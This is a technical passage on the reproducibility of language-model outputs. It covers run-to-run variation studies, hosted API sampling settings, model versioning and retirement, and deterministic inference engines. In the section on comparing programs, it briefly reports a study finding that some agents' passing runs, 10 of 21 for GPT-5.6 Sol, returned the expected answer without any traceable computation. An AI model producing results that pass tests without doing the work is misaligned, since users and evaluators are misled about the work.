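The bounds assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once the deviation rate is known, one run's result doesn't help predict the next. Hosted services can break this assumption because requests sent close together meet the same server load, software version and faults. Suppose a server returns 920 whenever it is busy, which is 60% of the time, and 870 whenever it is quiet. Ten requests sent in the same minute would all match, so they amount to one observation. Applying the formula to them as ten runs would give an upper bound of 26% on the deviation rate, yet two requests sent at random times would differ 48% of the time.

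In October 2026, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 fixed prompts to commercial models five times on each of two consecutive days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on every prompt in all five runs of each day. Between the two days, though, the verdict changed on one prompt through one of Google's services and on two through the other, under the same model name. Testing on a single day would have missed these changes.

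Failures can also come in clusters. In the 400-run study of AI attackers, overload errors ended 39 of Claude's 100 runs because the software did not retry after them. All 100 runs fell within one seven-hour window, so the measured variation mostly reflected Anthropic's capacity that day. It is best to report such failures separately, because they matter to anyone who depends on the service but are weak evidence of how the model's replies vary.

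The analyst can send requests one at a time, at different hours and on different days, because copies sent together may be processed in the same batch. If runs on the same day agree more often than runs on different days, the number of days is a better measure of the sample size than the number of runs.

### What repeated runs have found

The best-known measurements come from a study by Atil and colleagues, published in its final form in 2025. They gave five hosted models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. The study also reports the share of questions on which all ten runs agree, both for the raw text and for the extracted answers. These agreement rates can only stay level or fall as more runs are added, so a rate means little without the number of runs.

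On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o never gave identical text in all ten runs, and it gave the same answer every time on only 50 questions. It was right in every run on 44 questions and right in at least one run on 88, so it switched between right and wrong answers on 44. On the other six questions where its answer changed, it was wrong every time. On a simple navigation task, the same model's answers agreed on 99.6% of questions, but its text agreed on only 46%. Agreement tended to be lower when replies were longer. When the researchers ran the smallest model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output did not vary.

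All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Suzuki's measurements cover seven current models, each reached through two services, for fourteen deployments in total. Each prompt asked whether documents for a blood glucose meter met one regulatory requirement, and the model had to return a verdict, a reason and quoted evidence. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had at least one differing run out of five on the same day.

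| Model and service | Verdict | Evidence cited | Any text | Chance that two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |

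Over the two days, twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one verdict. The quoted evidence often changed even when the verdict stayed the same, which matters to an auditor who checks the quotations. Zero observed changes is weak evidence of repeatability, because five matching runs exclude only deviation rates above 45% for any one prompt. Suzuki also works for a company that sells a repeatable alternative. However, the comparison rules are explicit, and the study measures only agreement, not correctness.

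The best way to compare two settings or services is to run the same prompts through both and use a paired test, such as McNemar's, which counts only the prompts that were stable in one and unstable in the other. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the verdict changed on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. If the two services were equally steady, each of those four prompts would be equally likely to change through either one. All four would then fall on the same side with probability 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125, so the difference could easily be chance. When the full text is compared instead of the verdict, the split is 31 prompts to two, and the probability is below one in a million. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same test to tasks that an agent completes in every run.

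Agents vary more, because they make many model calls in a row. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 191 tasks. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it should be read alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for every model and had improved little in two years, although accuracy had risen. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

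Newer agents still score differently when they repeat a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on each of 50 professional tasks, scoring each run as pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks whose score changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a set of command-line tasks, the share ranged from 27% to 42% for five agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

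Estimates of how repeatable tasks are can vary from one round of measurement to the next. Sediqin and colleagues measured Sonnet twice in the same set-up. In one round, 25% of 87 tasks gave different results across runs. In the other, 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same set did. At the 25% rate, about 13 of the 50 would have varied, but 23 did. Small differences between agents in five-run studies therefore deserve little weight.

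An overall score doesn't show how often a model changes its answers or repeats the same mistakes. Pinhanez and colleagues asked small open models the same general-knowledge questions ten times. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 64.5% right at a low temperature, and that score barely moved between runs. But it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only 79% of the questions, so gains on some questions had offset losses on others. An older DeepSeek model gave the same wrong answer almost every time on a third of the questions.

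### Comparing programs

Comparing two programs as raw text counts every difference, even harmless ones. Comparing their parsed structure ignores layout and, if the tool allows it, variable names. It still treats a loop and a built-in function as different when both return the same table. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared repeated programs by syntax, structure, test outputs and correctness, and found significant variation in all four.

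Tests come closer to what users need, but they can still mislead. Two programs that each pass eight tests out of ten may fail different ones, so comparing the output of each test is better than comparing the number passed. A program can also return the expected number without calculating it. Sediqin and colleagues found that in 10 of 21 passing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 of 22 by Claude Opus 5, the answer did not come from any traceable computation.

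The most direct check is to run both programs on the same data in the same environment and compare the resulting tables. The analyst should first remove time stamps, sort the rows and round the figures to a sensible precision, because differences in time stamps, row order or the last digit would otherwise count as deviations. Agreement on one month's data doesn't guarantee agreement on the next month's, so the check should include deliberately awkward records, such as those with missing dates or large refunds.

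Comparing an agent's work across runs, for example by counting steps, can reveal little about repeatability. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Claude had the steadiest step count of four models, with a typical variation of 17.7%, but its command sequences and submitted code changes had an average similarity of only 0.13 between runs. High similarity can also be a sign of a shared fault. Gemini's code changes were more alike, at 0.42, partly because its runs got stuck repeating the same commands.

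### Comparing charts

Suzuki's method of checking the verdict, the evidence and the text separately also works for charts, where the corresponding layers are the plotted data, the encoding and the image. The encoding determines how data become marks, and includes the chart type, the column on each axis, the scale and the colours.

The safest source for the plotted data is the heights of the bars as drawn, because some plotting functions average or add up rows themselves. Two charts can therefore show different bars even if the program passes the same table to the plotting library. Charts with identical bar heights can still give different impressions, since an axis that starts at 900 makes a fall from 1,000 to 950 look like a fall by half.

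Comparing the encoding catches the changed axis and would have caught the analyst's switch from bars to a line. Some chart formats store the encoding as a plain list, which makes the comparison easy. With ordinary plotting code, the checking program has to inspect the finished chart object, because many settings come from defaults that aren't in the code. A match at this layer doesn't show that the numbers match, and a mismatch may be trivial, such as a different name for the same blue.

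An image comparison covers everything the reader sees, but it weighs differences by area. In a scatter plot of 800 by 500 pixels, a point six pixels wide covers about 28 of the 400,000 pixels, or 0.007%. A tolerance loose enough to ignore a new font would almost certainly miss the loss of that point. A slightly different background shade changes most of the image, so it would fail a strict test even though the data are the same. Image comparison is most useful when the software environment is fixed and any difference is worth investigating.

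## Settings and version pinning on hosted models

Users of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines, can send the same input every time, choose a model by name and, on some models, control the sampling. The provider decides everything else. In 2026 Anthropic and Google withdrew several of the sampling controls.

### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

In November 2023 OpenAI added a seed setting to its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its models. Developers who sent the same seed with every request and kept all other settings the same could get "(mostly) consistent outputs" from two models, according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Each reply included a system fingerprint, a short code for the combination of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), infrastructure and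 configuration that produced it. OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration a few times a year, and the fingerprint would change when it did. The fingerprint also changed whenever a developer altered a setting, so it was useful only for comparing otherwise identical requests.

In OpenAI's own example, five requests for a short news item about Mars, all with seed 123 and temperature zero, returned four different texts, even though the fingerprint was the same each time. The example doesn't show what the seed contributed, because OpenAI set the temperature to 0.7 for the five replies without a seed, and a seed has no effect at temperature zero.

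Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* compares requests with and without a seed, keeping the temperature at 0.7. Without a seed, three short stories about the origin of the universe were all different. With seed 42, the first two were identical and the third matched them for the first 19 words. The seed helped, but Microsoft warns that variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer replies are less repeatable.

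OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its older interface, now labels the seed and the fingerprint "deprecated", so new work shouldn't depend on them. OpenAI recommends its newer interface for new projects, but the reference for it, *Create a model response*, lists a temperature setting and no seed, and the reply contains no fingerprint.

Some developers had already lost faith in seeds and fingerprints. In the forum discussion *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, one recalled that fingerprints worked on only one model at the last check. In another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a commenter calls the 2023 feature a "false promise" because the models compute different probabilities on each run. That is too harsh, since Microsoft's example shows that a seed can repeat the random draws, though it could never remove the rounding differences.

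The same reply suggests setting top_p to 0.000001. Top_p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the given value, so a value this small leaves only the top token. This is in effect greedy decoding, which can still give different replies when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

### Sampling controls on newer models

Some newer models no longer let customers change the sampling settings. In April 2026 a developer moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 reported, in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, that Anthropic's API now rejected any non-default value for temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* similarly warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October, if it sets any of the three.

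Google removed the controls in stages. In May 2026, developers in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* discussed the loss of the temperature and top_p controls for that model, though the API still accepted them. Since July, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google has ignored all three settings, and it plans to return an error for them in later generations. Google still offers a seed, but its *Content generation parameters* describes this as a best-effort feature with no guarantee, and says that changing the model or another setting can alter the reply even if the seed stays the same.

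OpenAI still lists a temperature range of 0 to 2, but warns that support for the setting varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the New Brunswick study, GPT-5-mini accepted only the default of 1.

The effect of asking for temperature zero depends on the model and on the route the request takes. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many providers' models.

| Model and route | What happens to a temperature of zero |
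|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic | The API accepts it |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | The request runs without the setting |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google | The request runs without the setting |
| GPT-5-mini, from OpenAI | The model supports only a temperature of 1 |

An ignored setting is worse for repeatable work than an error. An error stops the program, but if the provider ignores a temperature of zero, the program keeps running and its log shows the wrong sampling settings for the replies. A model that rejects one unsupported setting may still ignore another. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error for a custom frequency penalty, which discourages repeated words, but silently ignores a custom temperature, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

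A higher temperature can make runs much less repeatable. In the earlier chart example, two runs choose the same chart type with probability 0.86 at a temperature of 0.2, but 0.42 at a temperature of 1.

Google explains its reason in one sentence of a migration guide, "The model manages its own sampling for optimal results," and the guide includes no measurements to support this. To make replies more repeatable, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules for the task. This is good advice for choices the prompt would otherwise leave open, but the model still samples, so the wording and code layout can change between replies.

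In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an anonymous developer lists work that depended on low temperatures, including data extraction, code generation for automated tests and customer service in regulated industries, and asks for three to six months' notice of such changes. The developer overstates parts of the argument, treating temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducible output, which it never was on a hosted service, and calling Gemini the only major API without sampling controls, though Opus 4.7 had lost them three months earlier. The point about research is stronger, because readers can't compare two studies' sampling settings if the provider doesn't disclose them.

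Some models also always reason before answering. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, lets customers set the amount of effort but not turn reasoning off. Reasoning adds tokens, and so more near-ties between candidate tokens, before the model writes the first line of code.

### What a snapshot fixes

The most useful setting is still a dated snapshot name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, instead of an alias. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and moved it to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Many newer names, such as claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6-astra, contain no date, so customers have to check the documentation to see whether each one refers to a fixed version.

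A snapshot fixes the weights, but it doesn't necessarily fix the serving software, the hardware or how the provider distributes requests among its machines. For example, the first two models to support the 2023 fingerprint had dated names, but OpenAI still expected to change their configuration several times a year.

OpenAI lets customers choose among several service tiers with different speeds and prices. If a request doesn't name a tier, the project's settings determine it. If a request does name one, the reply includes the tier that handled it, which can differ from the one requested. OpenAI doesn't say in its reference whether the tiers use the same hardware, so it is sensible to name a tier and save the one in the reply.

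OpenAI's prompt_cache_key setting applies to the prompt cache and does not turn on a response cache, although OpenAI describes it as a way to "cache responses for similar requests".

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A request can reach a different model even if the customer changes nothing. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. A program that named it would have kept running on 3.8 Flash without an error.

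The second change also removed control over temperature. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted a temperature setting through the API in May, but 3.6 Flash ignores it. A program that used 3.5 Flash at temperature zero would have lost both the model and the setting on the same day.

The change may not have reached everyone who used these names. In December 2026, Google's separate cloud platform still listed both 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as generally available, and gave May 2027 as the earliest retirement date for 3.5 Flash. Two colleagues using the same model name through different Google services could therefore get different models.

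The service around a model can change too. On 3 November, Anthropic announced that text from three models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a hidden watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Sonnet 4.6 might omit the watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k, which suggests that the watermark affects how the decoder picks tokens. If so, the same weights could return different text once the watermark is switched on.

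In October, Anthropic also restricted the web_fetch tool in its hosted agent service to addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. An agent that had been working out addresses itself would get errors instead of pages, even though its model had not changed.

Google and Anthropic listed these changes publicly, so a customer who read the notes could connect them with a change in results. Without a fingerprint, customers can detect smaller changes to the servers only from the replies. Suzuki found that verdicts changed from one day to the next under the same model name, but could not tell whether the provider had altered something.

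Control prompts help to separate a real change from ordinary variation. The analyst can run a fixed prompt on fixed data ten times when the company approves the report, and ten times again before each monthly run. Suppose the prompt returns 920 nine times out of ten at first and only three times out of ten later. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of counts. With twenty control prompts, about one may fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a single such result is a reason to repeat the test.

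Where the model supports it, the analyst can also ask OpenAI for the log probabilities of up to twenty of the most likely tokens at each position. These may shift before the text does, which would let the analyst notice a change earlier. They also vary with batching, so the analyst should compare several runs from each date.

### Retirement

Providers also eventually retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models can be withdrawn with about two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In early 2026, Google gave eleven days' notice before it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

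The table gives the date in the model's name or, for Gemini, its release date.

| Model | Dated | Notice given | End of service under that name | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
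| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google's Gemini API) | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None in the change log |

A monthly report built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have used the same snapshot for about 14 issues. An auditor couldn't rerun the first issue on Anthropic's API two years later. OpenAI lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but only case by case.

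Two months is enough time to run the old and new models side by side, but only if the analyst has already written down what counts as the same result. The analyst can then produce at least two monthly reports with each model, and any difference in the totals may come from a definition that the old model had been supplying without anyone noticing.

Providers also retire tools customers use to manage their work. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, then announced in June 2026 that it would shut the feature down on 30 November. A developer whose only copy of a prompt was stored there had to move it into their own code or lose it.

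### A checklist for hosted models

1. Use the most specific model name available, avoid "latest" and "preview" names, and record the retirement date.
2. Keep the full prompt and the tool definitions in your own files, and send them with every request.
3. Set the seed, temperature, reasoning effort and service tier wherever the model accepts them, and remove any setting that it ignores. To find out whether temperature has an effect, send one open-ended prompt many times at each end of the range. If the replies vary just as much at both ends, the setting probably does nothing.
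4. Fix the version of the client library, which sends the requests, and of the API. In October 2026 Anthropic released new client libraries that switch to a new API version by default, so a routine update can change how a request works.
5. Save the model name, service tier and any fingerprint that come back with each reply.
6. Before an important run, check the provider's change log and run the control prompts.
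7. Test the replacement model well before the old one retires.

These steps keep the input the same and make most deliberate changes visible. The provider still controls the batch, the hardware and the server configuration, so the same request can return different text a minute later. A control prompt can reveal that something has changed, but it cannot restore the old behaviour. Once the provider retires the snapshot, customers have only the code and replies they saved, unless they have arranged continued access.

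## Running a model so that it returns identical output

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can control how requests are batched, unlike a customer of a hosted service, and so can make the rounding repeat exactly. The simplest way is to process one request at a time, so that no other request affects the order of addition. This may suit one analyst with a spare GPU, but it would make a shared server much slower.

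Even when a request runs alone, its output can vary if a kernel gives different results for the same input. Qi and colleagues sent Qwen3-8B one request at a time on an Nvidia H100 GPU and, in one set-up, got two different texts from four greedy runs. They traced the variation to cuDNN, the library that handled attention by default, and the replies became identical once they disabled it. Sending a few long requests repeatedly can reveal this variation before you rely on any of the methods below.

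### One order of addition for every batch

Thinking Machines still processed requests in batches, but rewrote the kernels so that the batch would not affect the output. Most operations in a model work on each number separately, so the batch cannot affect them. It can affect three operations that add up long lists of numbers, and each of these needed its own fix.

The first is normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token. The batch-invariant version always computes each token's whole sum on one core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly.

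For matrix multiplication, Nvidia's standard library selects from many kernels based on the shape of the input. Thinking Machines compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every shape, which reduced speed by about 20%. However, *LLM-42* found Thinking Machines' kernels 63% slower than Nvidia's on a matrix from a small Llama model, and *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured batch-invariant multiplication at up to 36 times slower. The slowdown is largest where the standard kernel gains most from splitting long sums among cores.

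Attention needed two changes because the engine computes it in two phases. It reads the prompt in bulk (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decode). Some engines sum cached and new tokens separately, which is why 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones gave five partial sums instead of four in the earlier example. Thinking Machines writes the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always processes all 128 in the same layout.

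The other change is to have the kernel split a long sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. Suppose the kernel always uses four equal pieces. When the model processes a 2,000-token prompt in bulk, each piece covers 500 tokens, so the sum for token 1,000 breaks once, after token 500. When the model generates token 1,000, each piece covers 250 tokens and the sum breaks three times. The two sums can round differently. With a fixed size of, for example, 256 tokens, the sum for token 1,000 always breaks after tokens 256, 512 and 768.

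The deterministic kernels that made all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt identical are slower than standard ones. Thinking Machines measured the difference by sending 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, took 26 seconds with its standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard time.

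### Fixing the random draws

Greedy decoding returns identical output if the logits are identical. Sampling at higher temperatures also requires the same random draws each time. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same draws if the software generates random numbers for the whole batch together, because a request could get different numbers when its position in the batch changes.

SGLang, another open-source engine, solves this by computing the random numbers from each request's own seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the method, which adds a particular kind of random noise to the logits. For every token i in the vocabulary, a fixed formula turns the seed into a number u_i between 0 and 1, and the engine picks the token with the highest value of

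z_i / T − ln(−ln u_i)

where z_i is the logit and T the temperature. Noise of this shape, known as Gumbel noise, makes each token win exactly as often as the softmax says it should. In the chart example, the logits were 2.0 for "bar", 1.5 for "line" and 0.5 for "area". If a seed gives u values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the scores at T = 1 are 1.52, 2.17 and 0.87, and the model writes "line". The same seed and logits will give "line" every time, although a different seed might well give "bar".

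### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM now both offer these methods as an option. The operator turns them on in SGLang by adding one flag when starting the server, and in vLLM by setting an environment variable. The example in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed.

SGLang also had to change how it splits long prompts. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive together and the server processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. The normal scheduler takes all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where one user's prompt is split depends on the length of the other's. The deterministic mode splits prompts only at multiples of the attention split size, which is 2,048 tokens in this example.

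LMSYS ran each test 50 times on Qwen3-8B. The normal mode returned up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode returned the same output every time. With two of the three attention libraries LMSYS tried, the deterministic mode took 34% longer on average. LMSYS compared this favourably with the 60% that Thinking Machines measured, but the two tests used different workloads. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

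SGLang's mode does not always repeat seeded draws. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *DETENT* that seeded replies repeated as long as every request in the batch sampled with a temperature, but changed in all 20 of their test cases when one other request used greedy decoding or top_p. On a shared server, another user's settings could therefore change the analyst's chart.

A deterministic mode also slows down everyone who shares the server. *LLM-42* measured this with SGLang and a small Llama model. Ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens a second, and an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and the total fell to 415.

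### Checking a fast draft

The system that *LLM-42* describes, from Microsoft Research, keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the work they receive. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any place in the batch as long as the batch keeps the same shape. Zhao and colleagues write this as

F_n(PX) = P F_n(X)

where X is a batch of n requests, P reorders them, and F_n is the kernel for a batch of that size. Reordering the requests reorders the results and changes nothing else. Batch invariance is a stronger condition, because it requires the same result at every batch size too.

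LLM-42 drafts text with ordinary batching, then checks it by running the model again over a fixed number of tokens. Because the check always has the same shape, it rounds the same way each time. Suppose the last confirmed word is "draw" and the draft continues with "a line chart". If the check produces "a" and then "bar", the system keeps "a", replaces "line" with "bar", and discards "chart". It also replaces the draft's stored computation for the checked tokens, so that rounding errors from the draft cannot affect later ones. Every check confirms at least one new token, so generation cannot stall.

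Checking more tokens at a time adds less overhead per token but wastes more work when a check finds a mismatch. In a test with live traffic, LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that users can choose which requests need repeatable output. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second when one request had to be repeatable, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

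### Padding to a fixed shape

Zhao and colleagues argue that checking adds too much overhead when every request must be repeatable, as in a model evaluation. In their tests, LLM-42 was slower in that case than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It discarded 18% of its draft tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last figure may be higher because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a rounding difference can send a token to different experts.

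CoRun avoids the check by fixing the batch shape in advance. It processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in a batch of fixed size, 256 in the tests, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random draws to the request.

On three large models, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One decoding step for 32 requests took 19 milliseconds with the standard kernels, 88 with the batch-invariant ones and 33 with CoRun. CoRun's output was identical when checked, and the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, but the check was rather short, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per reply.

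CoRun suits large jobs much better than conversation. When 256 requests arrived at once, it produced only the first token of each reply for about 30 seconds because it was still processing prompts one at a time. When only one request was active, padding to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode it was meant to outperform. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LLM-42 is better when few requests need repeatable output or traffic is unpredictable.

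Qi and colleagues argue that CoRun wastes time by reading prompts one at a time and padding to the server's maximum. Their alternative, BlockLock, groups prompts of similar length and pads each one to a set width, such as 192 tokens for a 130-token prompt. A batch of four is then always a table of four rows by 192 columns, whatever the other three prompts contain. A second version packs the prompts into one long row, with the protected request at the end, and generates a reply only for that request.

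BlockLock's table version took about 54% less time than vLLM's batch-invariant mode and 5% to 7% more than standard vLLM. It ran about three times as fast as a copy of CoRun, but that test filled only four of CoRun's 256 places with requests, which is close to CoRun's worst case. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens and long replies, the copy of CoRun took 135 seconds and BlockLock took 141.

BlockLock gives identical output only while the batch size stays the same. A request can return different text in a batch of four than in a batch of eight, so the operator has to keep the batch size fixed. Qi and colleagues have not tested BlockLock on mixture-of-experts models.

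### Fixing how the engine chooses kernels

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels already treat a request the same way in any batch, and that the variation comes from the engine choosing a different kernel, or different parameters, as the batch changes. For example, the engine may set the number of attention splits based on the number of tokens in the batch.

The Detent system finds the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel and replaces them with constants. It treats the selection code as a network of dependencies and looks for the smallest set of values that cuts every path from the batch to that choice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs needed six constants, and Qwen3-30B-A3B needed nine. Detent then tries permitted values on sample traffic to find fast ones. This search took 10 to 19 minutes per workload.

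Testing which kernels agree would be impractical. One attention library has 18,472 configurations, and measuring each one once would take four GPUs almost five days. Reading the source code doesn't show which ones agree, either. Eighteen configurations for mixture-of-experts layers matched to the last bit, while two block sizes in an attention kernel gave different probabilities for 31 of 32 tokens.

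Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two tests at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

Xin and colleagues also adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on a small Llama model. The table shows LLM-42's median request completion time as a multiple of Detent's. Detent made every request repeatable, even where LLM-42 made only a few repeatable.

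| Share of requests that LLM-42 made repeatable | 12 requests a second | 18 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2.02 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 3.95 | 5.15 |

LLM-42 did better than Detent on one measure, processing up to 2.6% more text per second on long documents when at most 20% of requests were repeatable.

Detent's speed depends on choosing constants that suit the traffic. In one test on long documents, Detent took more than four times as long with constants chosen for short chats as with constants chosen for long documents. It is also harder to adopt than a flag, because someone has to write out the engine's selection rules in Detent's own language.

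In the same study, Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With the standard version of SGLang, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. With SGLang's deterministic mode, neither changed on any problem. Accuracy was 93% to 94% in every case, so making the output repeatable did not measurably affect it.

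### A definition and a test

These systems protect against different things, so "deterministic" on its own says little about what will repeat. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a definition that covers the whole engine. Fix the model and everything about the software and hardware that can affect the numbers. For each request, list the logits and the chosen token at every step. The engine is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting random state produce lists R₁ and R₂ such that

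R₁ ≤ R₂ or R₂ ≤ R₁

where A ≤ B means that A matches the beginning of B, bit for bit. The lists can differ in length because one run may stop early. This is the strictest of the four levels of sameness, and it must hold however the engine groups requests, cuts up prompts or uses its cache.

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes with four kinds of comparison, each between complete sets of logits:

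- **Batch:** the same prompt alone and in different batches.
- **Cuts:** the same prompt read in one piece and in several.
- **Write and read:** tokens the model wrote itself, and the same tokens read back as part of a prompt.
- **Cache:** the same prompt with and without part of it already in the cache.

The tests used two attention libraries in each engine, FlashAttention-3 and one written in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly.

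| Model | Engine and attention library | Batch (of 296) | Cuts (of 90) | Write and read (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
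| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four set-ups passed every test on the Llama model, but all four failed every kind of test on Gemma, a small model from Google. Some layers in Gemma attend to only a limited number of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 uses a length that covers the whole batch to decide whether that limit matters, so another user's long prompt can change which kernel runs. With Triton, SGLang uses different algorithms for reading and writing tokens, which explains the 3 matches out of 384.

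A mode can fail these tests because of tiny differences in the logits and still return the same text nearly every time. But a mode that repeats exactly on one model may not do so on another, so operators should test the model they plan to use.

Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It uses the same kernels whatever the load and comes with a machine-checked proof that each reply depends only on its own tokens and starting random state. The proof assumes the compiler and GPU work as expected. Vosti runs on a single GPU, does not support mixture-of-experts models and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

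### Returning to an earlier turn

The write-and-read and cache tests matter most to someone who returns to an earlier point in a conversation. Suppose the analyst goes back to the message after the first chart and asks for the axis in thousands again, with the same wording and seed. The server may still have the stored computation for the first exchange, part of which it produced while writing the reply. If it has cleared that memory to make room for other users, it has to read the whole exchange again as a prompt. If rounding differs between reading and writing, the new chart could depend on how busy the server was in the meantime, even if the engine passes every batch test.

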